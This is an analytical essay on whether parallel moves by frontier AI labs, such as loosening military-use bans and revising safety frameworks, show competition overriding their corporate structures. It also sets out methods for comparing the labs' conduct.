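# Whether parallel conduct at AI labs shows competition overriding corporate structure

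## The labs, who controls them, and the claim about competition

A frontier lab is a company that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are all frontier labs, but their formal control structures differ. A nonprofit foundation controls OpenAI, a trust with no financial stake picks most of Anthropic's directors, and the other three are, or belong to, ordinary for-profit companies controlled by their founders. Yet from 2024 on, several of them made similar changes at about the same time. They dropped limits on military use of their models and loosened their published safety commitments. Within months of each other, they also released reasoning models, which work through many intermediate steps before answering, and agents, which carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as a browser or a code repository. Some observers conclude that competition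 overrides corporate structure, and that a lab will end up doing what its rivals do regardless of what its charter requires.

A lab's governance structure is its legal form and the rules on who appoints its directors, who votes, and what the directors must consider. Two of the five labs are public benefit corporations (PBCs), for-profit companies whose directors must balance the interests of shareholders, the interests of people the company affects, and a stated public purpose. The labs' structures in late 2026 were as follows.

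| Lab | Legal form | Who appoints directors | Who holds the votes | What directors must weigh | Main investors | Changes, 2023 to late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | PBC under a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation | The Foundation, all of them | The Foundation, on board seats | Mission, shareholders, people affected | The Foundation, Microsoft, SoftBank | Capped-profit subsidiary of a nonprofit until October 2025, then a PBC |
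| Anthropic | PBC, listed on Nasdaq | Long-Term Benefit Trust, four of seven; shareholders, the rest | Seven co-founders, 50.1% of general votes | Mission, shareholders, people affected | Amazon, Google, public shareholders | Trust gained its board majority in stages; founders' share and listing in November 2026 |
| Google (Google DeepMind) | Part of Alphabet, a listed for-profit | Alphabet's shareholders | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, a little over half | Shareholders' interests | Public shareholders | Google merged its two AI research units in 2023; same corporate form |
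| Meta | Listed for-profit | Shareholders | Mark Zuckerberg, a majority | Shareholders' interests | Public shareholders | Same corporate form |
| xAI | Part of SpaceX, a listed for-profit | SpaceX's shareholders | Elon Musk has control | Shareholders' interests | Musk, public shareholders | Benefit corporation from April 2023 to May 2024; merged into SpaceX in 2026 |

DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, is a useful comparison. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI developers on safety, lists it as a plain for-profit company.

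### OpenAI

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with a legal duty to see that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most of what people can do) benefits all of humanity. *Why OpenAI's Corporate Structure Matters to AI Development* (Frazier, 2025) recounts that by 2019 OpenAI's leaders had decided that donations would never pay for frontier models. They set up a "capped-profit" subsidiary, in which investors could earn up to a fixed multiple of their investment and any surplus would go to the nonprofit. The subsidiary's operating agreement placed the duty to the mission above any obligation to make a profit, and the nonprofit's board had final authority.

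That board used its power on 17 November 2023, when it fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) describes the days that followed. By 18 November investors and employees were pressing for his return. On 20 November Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, announced that Altman would lead a new research lab there, and nearly 670 of about 700 employees signed a letter threatening to follow him. On 22 November he returned as chief executive under a new board.

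People who think corporate structure is weak cite this episode more than any other, and it shows that directors with full legal authority can lose. It is weaker evidence about competition between labs. The pressure came from staff, many of whom held valuable equity, and from Microsoft, an investor that offered them jobs. The board was not trying to hold back a product that a rival had already released. One can fairly read Microsoft's offer as competition for talent, but that is a different mechanism from matching a rival's conduct.

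The second test of OpenAI's structure had the opposite result, at least in part. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn the subsidiary into a PBC and release it from the nonprofit's control, which its leadership said was necessary to raise more money. Former employees and legal scholars asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to intervene. On 5 May 2025, after talks with both offices, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control. It completed the conversion on those terms in October 2025. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, held equity worth about $130 billion after the conversion, and its Safety and Security Committee continues to oversee safety across the whole company, according to the Future of Life Institute.

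So a charitable form dating from 2015 stopped the leadership from doing something it wanted to do ten years later, though it did not stop everything. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who signed the letters to the attorneys general, objected that the May 2025 plan did not limit investors' profits. He also pointed out to Frazier that a PBC's directors may balance the mission against profit, whereas the old duty put the mission first.

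Jesse Fried, a corporate law professor at Harvard, doubts that the Foundation will restrain OpenAI much. He argues that Altman chose the current board, and that nearly every director of the Foundation also sits on the board of the company it oversees. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, reports his view along with the Foundation's formal powers, which include appointing every director and vetoing safety decisions. Fried also predicts that if the structure makes it hard to list at a reasonable valuation, OpenAI may go back to the attorneys general and ask them to change the 2025 agreement.

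OpenAI's listing is running late. The company said on 9 June 2026 that it had filed confidentially for an initial public offering (IPO), and that some of its plans were "likely easier as a private company", according to The Straits Times' *ChatGPT owner OpenAI may delay IPO until 2027 on tech stock volatility* (2026). By 1 December the target was the first half of 2027. Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that OpenAI was struggling to raise up to $20 billion privately at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. In September it had wanted $30 billion at $1.4 trillion or more. The round had not closed. Neither report attributes the weak demand to the Foundation. Investors were looking at a quarterly operating loss of about $13.5 billion at OpenAI, compared with $567 million at Anthropic.

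### Anthropic

Seven people who had left OpenAI founded Anthropic in 2021 and designed its structure from scratch. It is a Delaware public benefit corporation (PBC) whose stated purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Unusually, it also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), whose financially disinterested trustees can elect and remove a majority of the directors. Under the 2023 design, the Trust's share of the board started below a majority and grew in stages, and a supermajority of stockholders could override the Trust. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that the required supermajority would also grow, on the theory that commitment matters more as the technology becomes more powerful.

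In a forum comment, the business ethicist Ewan Kingston dated the majority of Trust-appointed directors on Anthropic's board to 14 April 2026, when Anthropic announced it. One director, Jay Kreps, left on 22 May, which by Kingston's count left three Trust appointees and three other directors. Anthropic's conduct in 2024 and 2025 came before the Trust-appointed majority, so it can't be attributed to a Trust-controlled board.

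The full arrangement became public on 26 October 2026 with the prospectus for Anthropic's listing, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). It sets out five classes of common stock:

- Class T is a single share in the Trust's hands. It elects and removes the directors who make up the board's majority, and has no economic rights.
- Class F is also a single share. A company that the co-founders own, the Founder LLC, holds it, and it carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the remaining directors.
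- Class A is what the public can buy, at one vote a share.
- Class N has the same economic rights as Class A and no votes except where the law requires them. It goes mainly to strategic business partners.
- Class E goes to employees other than the co-founders, who can vote it only on certain limited matters.

Amazon and Google are among the Class N holders, so two of the largest investors have almost no voting power. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, describes the terms of the founders' share. New stock cannot dilute it. If most of the founders cannot agree, the share votes in the same proportions as the public's Class A stock. It disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in the LLC for 90 days. After that, according to a Reuters report on KSL, the board splits into three groups with staggered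 three-year terms, which makes a hostile takeover slower and harder.

The Trust's power is limited because it works through board seats, and the trustees cannot dismiss the chief executive themselves, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes. Who can overrule the Trust matters more, and accounts of this differ. In June 2026 Fried described a "kill switch" that let a supermajority of investors end the Trust. He thought this made the arrangement workable, since trustees who fear removal will back off. After the October filing, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. If he is right, the power to overrule it has shifted considerably from outside investors towards insiders. This matters for the claim about competition because shareholders who want Anthropic to match a rival's product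 or contract can sell their stock but cannot outvote the founders.

The trust's influence also depends on what its trustees would want to prevent, since they could hold real power and still see nothing to object to. In October 2026 four of the five seats were filled: Neil "Buddy" Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke; and Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. Mowshowitz calls this a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Kingston, writing before Stubbs joined, had a similar worry about who would speak up about the risk of losing control of AI systems.

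Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 under the ticker ANT. The company sold 980 million shares at $83 and raised $81.3 billion, the largest IPO on record. Reports of its value that day range from $1.1 trillion to $2 trillion because they use different share counts and prices. At the offer price, Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion counting only outstanding shares, and about $1.5 trillion counting employees' options and other stock not yet issued, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). With the larger share count, it was worth about $2 trillion at the opening price of $111.50, the figure in The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026), and $1.75 trillion at the closing price of $97.17, the figure in Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest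 Wall Street IPO ever*.

Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with $69.8 billion due within twelve months. The founders' control of the votes makes a shareholder resolution easier to ignore, but it does not provide the money to meet these commitments.

### Google, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind has no mission body of its own with power over Google's board. It is part of Google, which belongs to Alphabet. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold a little over half of Alphabet's votes through shares that carry ten votes each. Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta in the same way. Founder control insulates a company from its investors, but it does not determine how the founder will use that freedom. Meta spent years resisting shareholder activists who raised children's safety at its annual meetings, and in August 2026 it agreed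 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve such concerns. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* presents this history as a warning for Anthropic's investors.

xAI is the one lab that had a public-benefit form and gave it up. Elon Musk's company incorporated in Nevada in March 2023, became a benefit corporation (Nevada's near equivalent of a PBC) that April, and ended that status in May 2024. The Future of Life Institute adds that xAI went on describing itself in court as a benefit corporation as late as May 2025. The change came in the same month that news broke of xAI's $6 billion funding round, which invites an obvious explanation, though the matching dates are all there is to support it. SpaceX, another Musk company, absorbed xAI in early 2026 and listed that June, with power concentrated in Musk's hands.

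The labs' corporate structures are less varied than the puzzle implies. Founders now hold the deciding votes at four of the five labs, including Anthropic, though Anthropic's founders share the board with the Trust. Ownership also overlaps. Google competes with Anthropic but owns a stake in it worth more than $100 billion at the offer price, and Microsoft has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic. Some of the similarity in conduct might therefore come from similar control rather than from competition overriding structure. The structures also changed during the years in question, partly because the labs needed capital, so one cannot treat them as fixed causes of the labs' conduct.

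### Five terms and three versions of the claim

*Parallel conduct* means similar actions by several parties within a short period, whatever the cause. For example, a town's three bakeries (a cooperative, a family firm and a branch of a chain) might all start opening on Sundays within two months.

*Convergence* means a measured fall in the differences between firms, and parallel conduct can happen without it. If three bakeries that open for 40, 50 and 60 hours a week each add six hours, they all move in the same direction, but the differences between their hours stay the same.

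Suppose the cooperative's rules forbade Sunday work, and its members dropped the rule because the chain was taking their customers. This is *competitive override*, in which a rival leads an organization to do what its governance structure would otherwise have prevented. Suppose instead that the town had just repealed a ban on Sunday trading, and each bakery would have opened even if the other two had stayed shut. Then the explanation is a *common cause*, an outside change that leads each to act alike even if none responds to the others. Or suppose the cooperative never had a rule about Sundays, and its members always thought the point was to sell more bread. Then Sunday opening is *mission-compatible conduct*, an action that the stated purpose, as the leaders read it, never ruled out.

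Someone who sees only that three shops are open on a Sunday cannot tell which of these causes is responsible. The causes can also combine. For example, the repeal of a ban may make Sunday trading possible, and customers queuing at a rival shop may then make it urgent.

People who say that competition overrides structure may mean any of three things, and the evidence that would count against each is different.

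1. *No effect.* Structure makes no difference to conduct. If Anthropic and Meta exchanged their governing rules overnight, both would carry on as before. A single well-documented case in which structure changed what a lab did would refute this. OpenAI's retreat in May 2025 comes close, although what it changed was who controls OpenAI, and the effect on OpenAI's models and contracts is much harder to see.
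2. *Breaking point.* Structure restrains a lab while restraint is cheap, and yields once abstaining becomes costly. This version expects differences between labs when little is at stake, and expects them to vanish as the stakes rise. It is more plausible than *no effect* and easier to abuse, because a defender can dismiss any lasting restraint as not yet expensive enough. One has to estimate the cost before looking at what the lab did.
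3. *Manner only.* Structure affects how a lab does something, such as the timing, the contract terms or the safeguards, while competition sets the direction. The trouble is where to draw the line. If a lab sells to the military but refuses certain uses, is that a different manner or a different direction? Someone who decides after seeing the facts can always save the theory.

The versions do not stand or fall together. Evidence that labs kept different contract terms would sink *no effect* and leave *manner only* untouched.

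### Who thinks structure matters

Anthropic has argued most directly that structure matters. After Altman's firing, its investors and customers asked whether the same could happen at Anthropic, and its general counsel, Brian Israel, told them it could not, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. Frazier also thinks structure matters, because it affects who invests, which employees stay and how much computing a lab can buy, and so perhaps how soon artificial general intelligence arrives. He wants a federal charter for frontier labs to replace supervision by two state attorneys general. Hedley and his co-signers presumably think legal form matters too, since they wrote to those attorneys general.

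The Harvard Law Review's survey *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law* takes Altman's return as a sign that OpenAI may already have drifted far from its original commitments, despite its novel structure. Some go further and hold that only profit-seeking labs can stay at the frontier. An essay on LexBlog credits leadership conviction, rather than corporate form, for Anthropic's resistance in its 2026 dispute with the Pentagon. If leaders' conviction explains the differences between labs, then corporate structure does not, but competition did not determine the outcome either.

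Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, contradict the sceptics' claim that corporate structure has no effect, though they often sound like the sceptics' allies. They object to what they call self-appointed mission guardians, people who can override investors for the sake of a mission, because such guardians may hurt both investors and the mission. Guardians could do this harm only if they affected the company's conduct, so the objection implies that structure can matter.

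Fan and Nguyen think the novel structures are full of conflicts, and they propose that the law require AI startups to have a board-level safety committee. A common rule has an advantage over a single lab's charter because a lab that obeys it does not fall behind rivals who must obey it too. As they frame it, though, the rule is for startups, and Google and Meta, two of the five labs here, are not startups.

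On the day of the listing, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised that the company would "not bend to either business or political pressure", in a message reproduced in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. But three weeks earlier, Mowshowitz had taken the prospectus to mean that Anthropic would accept outside evaluators on its own but slow development only if the whole industry did, and that it expected to lose to its rivals if it failed to build AI that improves itself. That reading is close to the *breaking point* version of the claim, even though Anthropic's public shareholders cannot outvote its founders.

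## Choosing which actions to compare

The argument that competition overrides structure usually starts from a list of similar actions that several labs took, such as dropping bans on military use. Anyone who looks for such similarities will find some, whether or not competition caused them. Researchers therefore have to decide what to compare, and how, before looking at what the labs did.

### Listing actions by a rule

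Political scientists call this mistake selecting on the dependent variable, or picking cases because they show the outcome one wants to explain. *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (Geddes 1990) gives an example from research on economic growth. Scholars studying why some developing countries had grown so fast usually looked at Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico. All five governments had kept tight control over workers, and many of the scholars concluded that repressing labour helps growth. Geddes scored labour repression from 1 (free unions, fairly frequent legal strikes) to 4 (unions illegal or wholly controlled, or severe violence against workers) and compared the scores with growth from 1960 to 1982 across a much wider set of developing countries. Repression accounted for about 7% of the variation in growth, and the slope was slightly negative. Her test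 left out other influences on growth, so it could not refute the theory, but it showed that the evidence people had been citing did not support it.

Among East Asian countries alone, repression did seem to go with growth. Specialists who studied only that region had not picked countries for their growth, but East Asia grew unusually fast, so their results were biased much as if they had. News coverage may create a similar bias with AI labs, because a third lab lifting its military ban is more newsworthy than a lab leaving its policy unchanged for another year.

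*Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (Frimpong, 2026) compares Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, and finds that competitive pressure weakened ethical oversight at all four. But the companies were chosen partly because they had documented governance controversies, internal dissent or ethical disputes. A company whose oversight had worked without controversy would have had trouble qualifying, and the study does not include Anthropic or xAI. This selection is defensible for Frimpong's purpose, which was to develop a concept rather than measure how common the problem is, but it cannot support a general claim about how competition affects oversight.

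Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* has the same problem. It draws on a log of policy changes kept by the Midas Project, a nonprofit. All its examples, from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, are of safety commitments that failed to hold. They show that this happens, but to know how often, one would also need the cases where a commitment held.

A better list includes every action of a given kind. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) tried to collect every public version of twelve AI developers' safety frameworks (published policies on which model capabilities require which safeguards) and traced 710 commitments from one version to the next. This approach includes cases that a list of failures would miss, such as Google DeepMind's April 2026 revision, which strengthened ten commitments and weakened or removed six. Including such cases doesn't necessarily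 help people who doubt the claim about competition, though. Across all the revisions Zhu traced, 75% of material changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document.

Similar collections exist for other documents. From September 2023 to December 2025, Open Terms Archive's *Generative AI Contrib* tracked 141 sets of terms from 48 generative AI services, checking for changes twice a day. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) covers 74 past versions of privacy policies from 11 companies. Military contracts are harder to collect, because a list can include only disclosed deals.

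For the five labs, a workable rule would be to list every change to permitted uses, every revision of a safety framework, and every first release of a reasoning model or an agent between 1 January 2024 and 31 October 2026. The end date matters because a count that stops just after the last lab adopts a practice will miss any lab that later abandons it.

People can still dispute the rule. *Insights and Pitfalls*, a later essay on selection bias in qualitative research, points out that debates about such bias often concern how to define the outcome and which frame of comparison is right. For example, adding Microsoft and Amazon to the five labs would bring in two more ordinary for-profit companies but no new mission-based structure.

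### Writing down what each structure predicts

For each action on the list, one should record whether the lab's governance structure at the time required, permitted or forbade it, because only a forbidden action can be evidence that competition overrode the structure.

Google's and Meta's directors answer to shareholders, and few lawful and profitable actions are off limits to them. Their conduct may show where the industry is heading, but it can't show competition overriding a restraint they never had. Of the five labs, only OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (until it gave up its benefit status in May 2024) could provide an example of competition overriding corporate structure.

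Even at those labs, the answer will often be "permitted". Anthropic's stated purpose includes developing advanced AI, and a reasoning model is advanced AI, so releasing one doesn't suggest that competition overrode the company's structure unless the release was irresponsible. The purpose also includes the word "responsible", and honest readers may disagree about whether a given military contract meets that standard. When they do, the action should be marked "unclear" and count for neither side.

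The "assist clause" in OpenAI's charter provides a sharper test. As the Future of Life Institute describes it, OpenAI would stop competing with a safety-conscious project that shares its values and help it instead, to avoid a race in the late stages of developing artificial general intelligence (AGI). If such a project got close to AGI and OpenAI raced against it, OpenAI would violate its own stated principles. We would still need to know who could have stopped it.

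A lab's policies are also different from its structure. Its leaders write its usage policy and safety framework and can usually rewrite them. In February 2026, Anthropic changed a policy when it dropped its commitment to pause development. Its structure was overridden only if the directors' duties or the Long-Term Benefit Trust would otherwise have kept that commitment in place.

Ideally, the person writing the predictions would not know what the labs did later. Anyone who follows AI already will, but two people can separately write predictions from the governing documents and record where they disagree. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) is a useful model for the rest of the procedure. Rost set the criteria for choosing cases before rating any of them, asked the same six questions about each of six AI governance arrangements, listed four excluded cases with reasons,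 and stated which findings would count against the conclusions.

### Direction, date, terms and intensity

Two labs can make changes that are alike in only one respect. Suppose Alder, a for-profit lab, and Birch, a lab controlled by a nonprofit, both ban police forces from using their models, then lift their bans in the same year.

| Measure | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Direction: which way the lab moved from its own earlier position | Lifts the ban | Lifts the ban |
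| Date: when it moved | March | November |
| Terms: what it now allows, and on what conditions | Any lawful use | Paperwork only, with no facial recognition |
| Intensity: how much it does | Sells to 60 police forces | Runs one trial with 25 officers |

A headline saying that AI labs have dropped their police bans would be accurate but would cover only the first row. The *manner only* version of the claim fits all four rows, while the *no effect* version would need some other explanation for the remaining three. Fixing the measures in advance means that a refusal to allow facial recognition counts as a difference in terms, whichever version it supports.

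Deciding whether a change strengthens or weakens a commitment also requires rules. Of the 306 material changes to existing commitments that Zhu traced, 54 tightened a commitment in one respect and loosened it in another. Zhu counted these as weakenings, and leaving them out lowers the share of weakenings from 75% to 70%. Zhu counted a change as material only if it altered a commitment's scope, its threshold, who acts, how strong the obligation is, what the developer discloses, or what follows from a result. These figures are approximate, since language models helped with the coding and no second person coded the changes independently.

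Measuring intensity requires figures such as revenue, customers or staff. It helps to compare these with the lab's size, because a contract that would transform a small lab might be a minor account at Google.

### Which date counts

Google's Jules and OpenAI's Codex are both coding agents that work on a customer's code repository. Which company came first depends on the date one uses.

| Dating rule | Jules | Codex | Who was first |
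|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement | December 2024 | May 2025 | Google, by about five months |
| Preview | 19–20 May 2025 | The week before 19 May 2025 | OpenAI, by days |
| General availability | 6 August 2025 | 6 October 2025 | Google, by two months |

The first two dates for Jules come from Korevec's *Build with Jules, your asynchronous coding agent* (2025) and from the blogger Simon Willison (2025). Willison tried the beta a day before Google's post and noted that Codex had come out the previous week. The last row is based on Google's *Jules is out of beta!* (2025) and OpenAI's *Codex is now generally available* (2025).

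It is better to define each stage by what outsiders could do with the product than by the companies' own labels, which can mislead. Google opened the Jules beta to everyone wherever its Gemini model was available, with no waiting list. One could reasonably call that general availability, which would make Google first by four and a half months instead of two.

Which date to use for each action depends on the question. Announcement dates suit the question of who might have been responding to whom, because rivals can start reacting once a product is announced. For questions about lost business, the date the product became available is better, since customers can't switch to it before then. An analyst should choose which date to use before calculating any gap, and report the alternatives if they change the order. None of these dates shows when a lab decided to build the product, which may have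 been well before its rival announced anything.

The date printed on a policy can be misleading. Meta's Frontier AI Framework is dated 3 February 2025, but Zhu found that by 28 March Meta had replaced the file with a different text under the same version number. The new text dropped the words "match or", so the framework no longer covered models that only matched the frontier. Archived copies are a better source for dating such changes.

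### What five labs cannot show

Geddes could check her theory against dozens of countries, but this comparison has only five labs, each with its own structure. Anthropic has a trust that Meta lacks, but the two also differ in their founders, age and size, and Meta makes its money mainly from advertising. If Anthropic behaves differently from Meta, any of these differences could be the reason.

Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic, the two labs with a mission-based body above or on the board, were the two most restrained of the five labs on every measure. There are ten possible pairs among five labs, so if structure made no difference and every pair were equally likely to be the most restrained, this pair would still rank that way by chance one time in ten. Researchers usually want a probability of one in twenty or lower before they call a result statistically significant, so even a perfect pattern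 would fall short.

Adding more actions doesn't solve this. Thirty actions by five labs make 150 entries, but they are still the choices of the same five companies under mostly the same leaders. Selecting labs at random doesn't help either. Seawright and Gerring (2008), in *Case Selection Techniques in Case Study Research*, warn that drawing a very small sample purely at random is likely to cause serious problems. With so few labs, it makes more sense to include all of them.

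Rost faced a similar limit. Oversight looked weaker where AI systems were more capable, but the arrangements for those systems may also have had weaker designs for unrelated reasons, and Rost could not separate the two explanations with six cases.

xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic all changed their structure during the period. Comparing each lab with its own past helps somewhat, because its founders and business differ less before and after the change than they do between labs. But the market also changes over that time, and a need for capital that leads a lab to change its structure may also change its conduct directly.

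### The comparison table

Each action on the list gets its own copy of this table.

| Lab | Structure's prediction | Direction | Date | Terms | Intensity | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | | | | | | |
| Anthropic | | | | | | |
| Google | | | | | | |
| Meta | | | | | | |
| xAI | | | | | | |
| DeepSeek (comparison) | | | | | | |

The most common error is to leave out labs that made no change. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), from a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports that sixteen companies agreed around the May 2024 AI summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks, and four more joined later. By December 2025 only twelve companies had published one, so at least eight of the twenty had not. Five of the twelve had still issued only one labelled version when Zhu collected the frameworks in 2026. An account of how AI companies keep rewriting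 their safety frameworks would probably omit all of these labs. The table includes a row for each lab that made no change, with "no change by 31 October 2026" under direction.

It is also easy to count one decision several times. Zhu's dates show seven companies, including Meta and xAI, publishing their first frameworks or drafts between 3 and 17 February 2025. The Seoul pledge had a deadline that month, so the shared decision was the pledge, and the documents mostly carried it out, even though the timing looks like a rush to copy one another. Their terms are still worth comparing. A single lab can likewise put one decision in two documents, as when Anthropic revised its main safety policy in July 2026 and about two weeks later adjusted a threshold in a separate compliance document to match.

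People filling in the last column can easily mistake silence for assent. xAI revised its framework four times without publishing an explanation, and the correct entry is "none given" because, as Zhu stresses, silence is not evidence of intent. A board or trust that doesn't object publicly may have objected in private or never considered the matter, so its silence doesn't show approval. When a lab gives a reason, the entry should record who gave it and when. Gallagher cites Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, who told TIME that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". Such a statement is better evidence of competitive pressure than a matching date, although executives also have an interest in blaming rivals for unpopular decisions.

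The table can record only what labs do in public. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, point out that a company might strengthen its internal processes while simplifying the published document, or do the reverse.

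## Comparing military policies and contracts, 2024 to 2025

At the start of 2024, OpenAI and Meta banned military use of their models, and Google had promised not to build AI for weapons. By February 2025, OpenAI had deleted its ban, Meta had made an exception to its own, and Google had withdrawn its promise. Anthropic had written exceptions for government agencies. In July 2025, the US Defense Department gave four of the five labs contracts with the same maximum value. All of the policy changes loosened restrictions, but the labs' rules differed from one another both before and after.

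### OpenAI deletes a blanket ban

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policies banned activity with a high risk of physical harm, and listed "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. That day OpenAI replaced the page with one that prohibited using the service "to harm yourself or others". The new page gave developing or using weapons as an example but no longer mentioned "military and warfare". OpenAI did not announce the deletion. It became widely known through The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024), published two days later.

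OpenAI spokesperson Niko Felix first said the rewrite was meant to set out principles that are easy to remember and apply. He later added that OpenAI wanted to pursue "national security use cases that align with our mission", such as cybersecurity tools for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. According to a fuller statement in Verdict, OpenAI was already working with DARPA and did not know whether its own ban on "military" uses covered this work.

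Before OpenAI changed its rule, its main investor, Microsoft, was a major defence contractor that resold OpenAI's software. The Intercept also found signs that US military personnel were already using custom versions of ChatGPT for paperwork. The old ban may not have restrained much, and in 2023 OpenAI would not tell The Intercept whether it would enforce it.

Felix also declined to say whether the new rule against harm covered all military use. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University, thought the change left OpenAI room to support military operations as long as the work did not directly involve developing weapons. She considered that distinction disingenuous because command and control systems are part of how a weapon works.

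Eleven months later OpenAI took on work of roughly the kind she had described. On 4 December 2024 it announced a partnership with Anduril, which makes drones and command systems for the military. The joint release, reproduced in ASDNews' *Anduril Partners with OpenAI to Advance US AI Leadership and* (2024), said the companies planned to train models on Anduril's data about drone threats and help soldiers "detect, assess and respond to" attacks from the air. The companies warned that the United States might lose its technological edge to China, and Altman said the work would protect US military personnel. Defending soldiers against drones is easier to reconcile with a ban on harming people than most military work is. But responding to a drone often means shooting it down, so OpenAI must have read its remaining ban on using weapons fairly narrowly, or thought it did not cover a system that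 only informs the person who fires.

### Anthropic and Meta write exceptions

Anthropic had no blanket military ban to delete in mid-2024, because its policy did not exclude military customers as such. The policy did prohibit designing or producing weapons. It also prohibited tracking people without their consent, including for "battlefield management applications".

Anthropic's exceptions for government customers are more safely dated to 26 June 2024 than to 6 June. On 10 May, Anthropic announced in *Updating our Usage Policy* (2024) that new rules would take effect on 6 June. Two archived texts carry that effective date, but only one, Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024), says the company may agree different restrictions with certain government customers if it judges the safeguards adequate. Presumably the company added this clause later and left the date unchanged. Anthropic explained the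 exceptions in a post that Best of AI's *Expanding Access to Claude for Government* (2024) dates to 26 June.

Under the exceptions, agencies that Anthropic had carefully selected could use its Claude models for legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis. The company's examples were combating human trafficking, identifying covert influence or sabotage campaigns, and warning of possible military action early so that diplomats had time to prevent it. Its bans on weapons, censorship, disinformation campaigns and malicious cyber operations remained. The exceptions applied only to models at AI Safety Level 2, a tier in Anthropic's safety framework. In the same post, Anthropic announced that two Claude models were on sale to US intelligence agencies through Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. Its stated reason was that AI could help elected governments serve their citizens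 and promote peace and security.

Anthropic's help page *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* (16 March 2026) has the same structure. It adds domestic surveillance to the named prohibitions that government customers cannot be exempted from. Anthropic and the Pentagon were by then openly disputing this issue. The criteria for choosing agencies include each agency's legal powers and its level of independent and democratic oversight.

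Meta's exception was wider. Its use policy for Llama 3, a model anyone can download for free, banned uses related to "Military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage". On 4 November 2024, Meta's president of global affairs, Nick Clegg (2024), announced in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* that Llama would be available to US defence and national security agencies and their contractors. He named fourteen partners, including Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril. The New York Times, as quoted in Slashdot's *Meta Permits Its AI Models To Be Used For US Military Purposes*, described the move as an exception to the use policy and reported that Meta would also share Llama with the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

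Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, which covers the models it released in 2025, keeps the same wording on military uses and warfare, so the ban still applies to everyone Meta has not exempted. Meta widened the exemptions in September 2025, when its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan (2025), in *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies*, extended access to France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, NATO and the institutions of the European Union. He also described a pilot project with the US Army on equipment repairs and a programme with Anduril to build wearable devices for soldiers.

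Anthropic and Meta both made exceptions for government, but the exceptions differed in ways that a table recording only the direction of each change would miss. Anthropic permitted one named activity and kept its weapons ban for the agencies it exempted, while Meta exempted certain users and let them decide most of the uses. One of Clegg's examples was Scale AI, a contractor that was adapting Llama for planning operations and identifying adversaries' vulnerabilities. Meta had no defence sales in the ordinary sense, but contractors had evidently started working with Llama before the exception was public, since Scale AI's work was already under way when Clegg wrote.

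### Three announcements in a month

Three days after Meta's post, on 7 November 2024, Anthropic and Palantir announced that US intelligence and defence agencies could use Claude inside Palantir's software, on AWS. The system's Impact Level 6 accreditation allows it to handle classified data. The companies listed uses such as processing large amounts of data, reviewing documents and helping officials decide in time-sensitive situations "while preserving their decision-making authorities". Anthropic's head of sales, Kate Earle Jensen, said the company was proud to bring responsible AI to classified environments. Counting the Anduril deal, three labs announced defence partnerships within 30 days.

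Anthropic is unlikely to have been responding to the lab before it, though the timing could suggest that. Claude had already become available in Palantir's platform earlier that month, and the exceptions that allowed intelligence work dated from June. Three days would also have been too little time to connect a model to a classified system.

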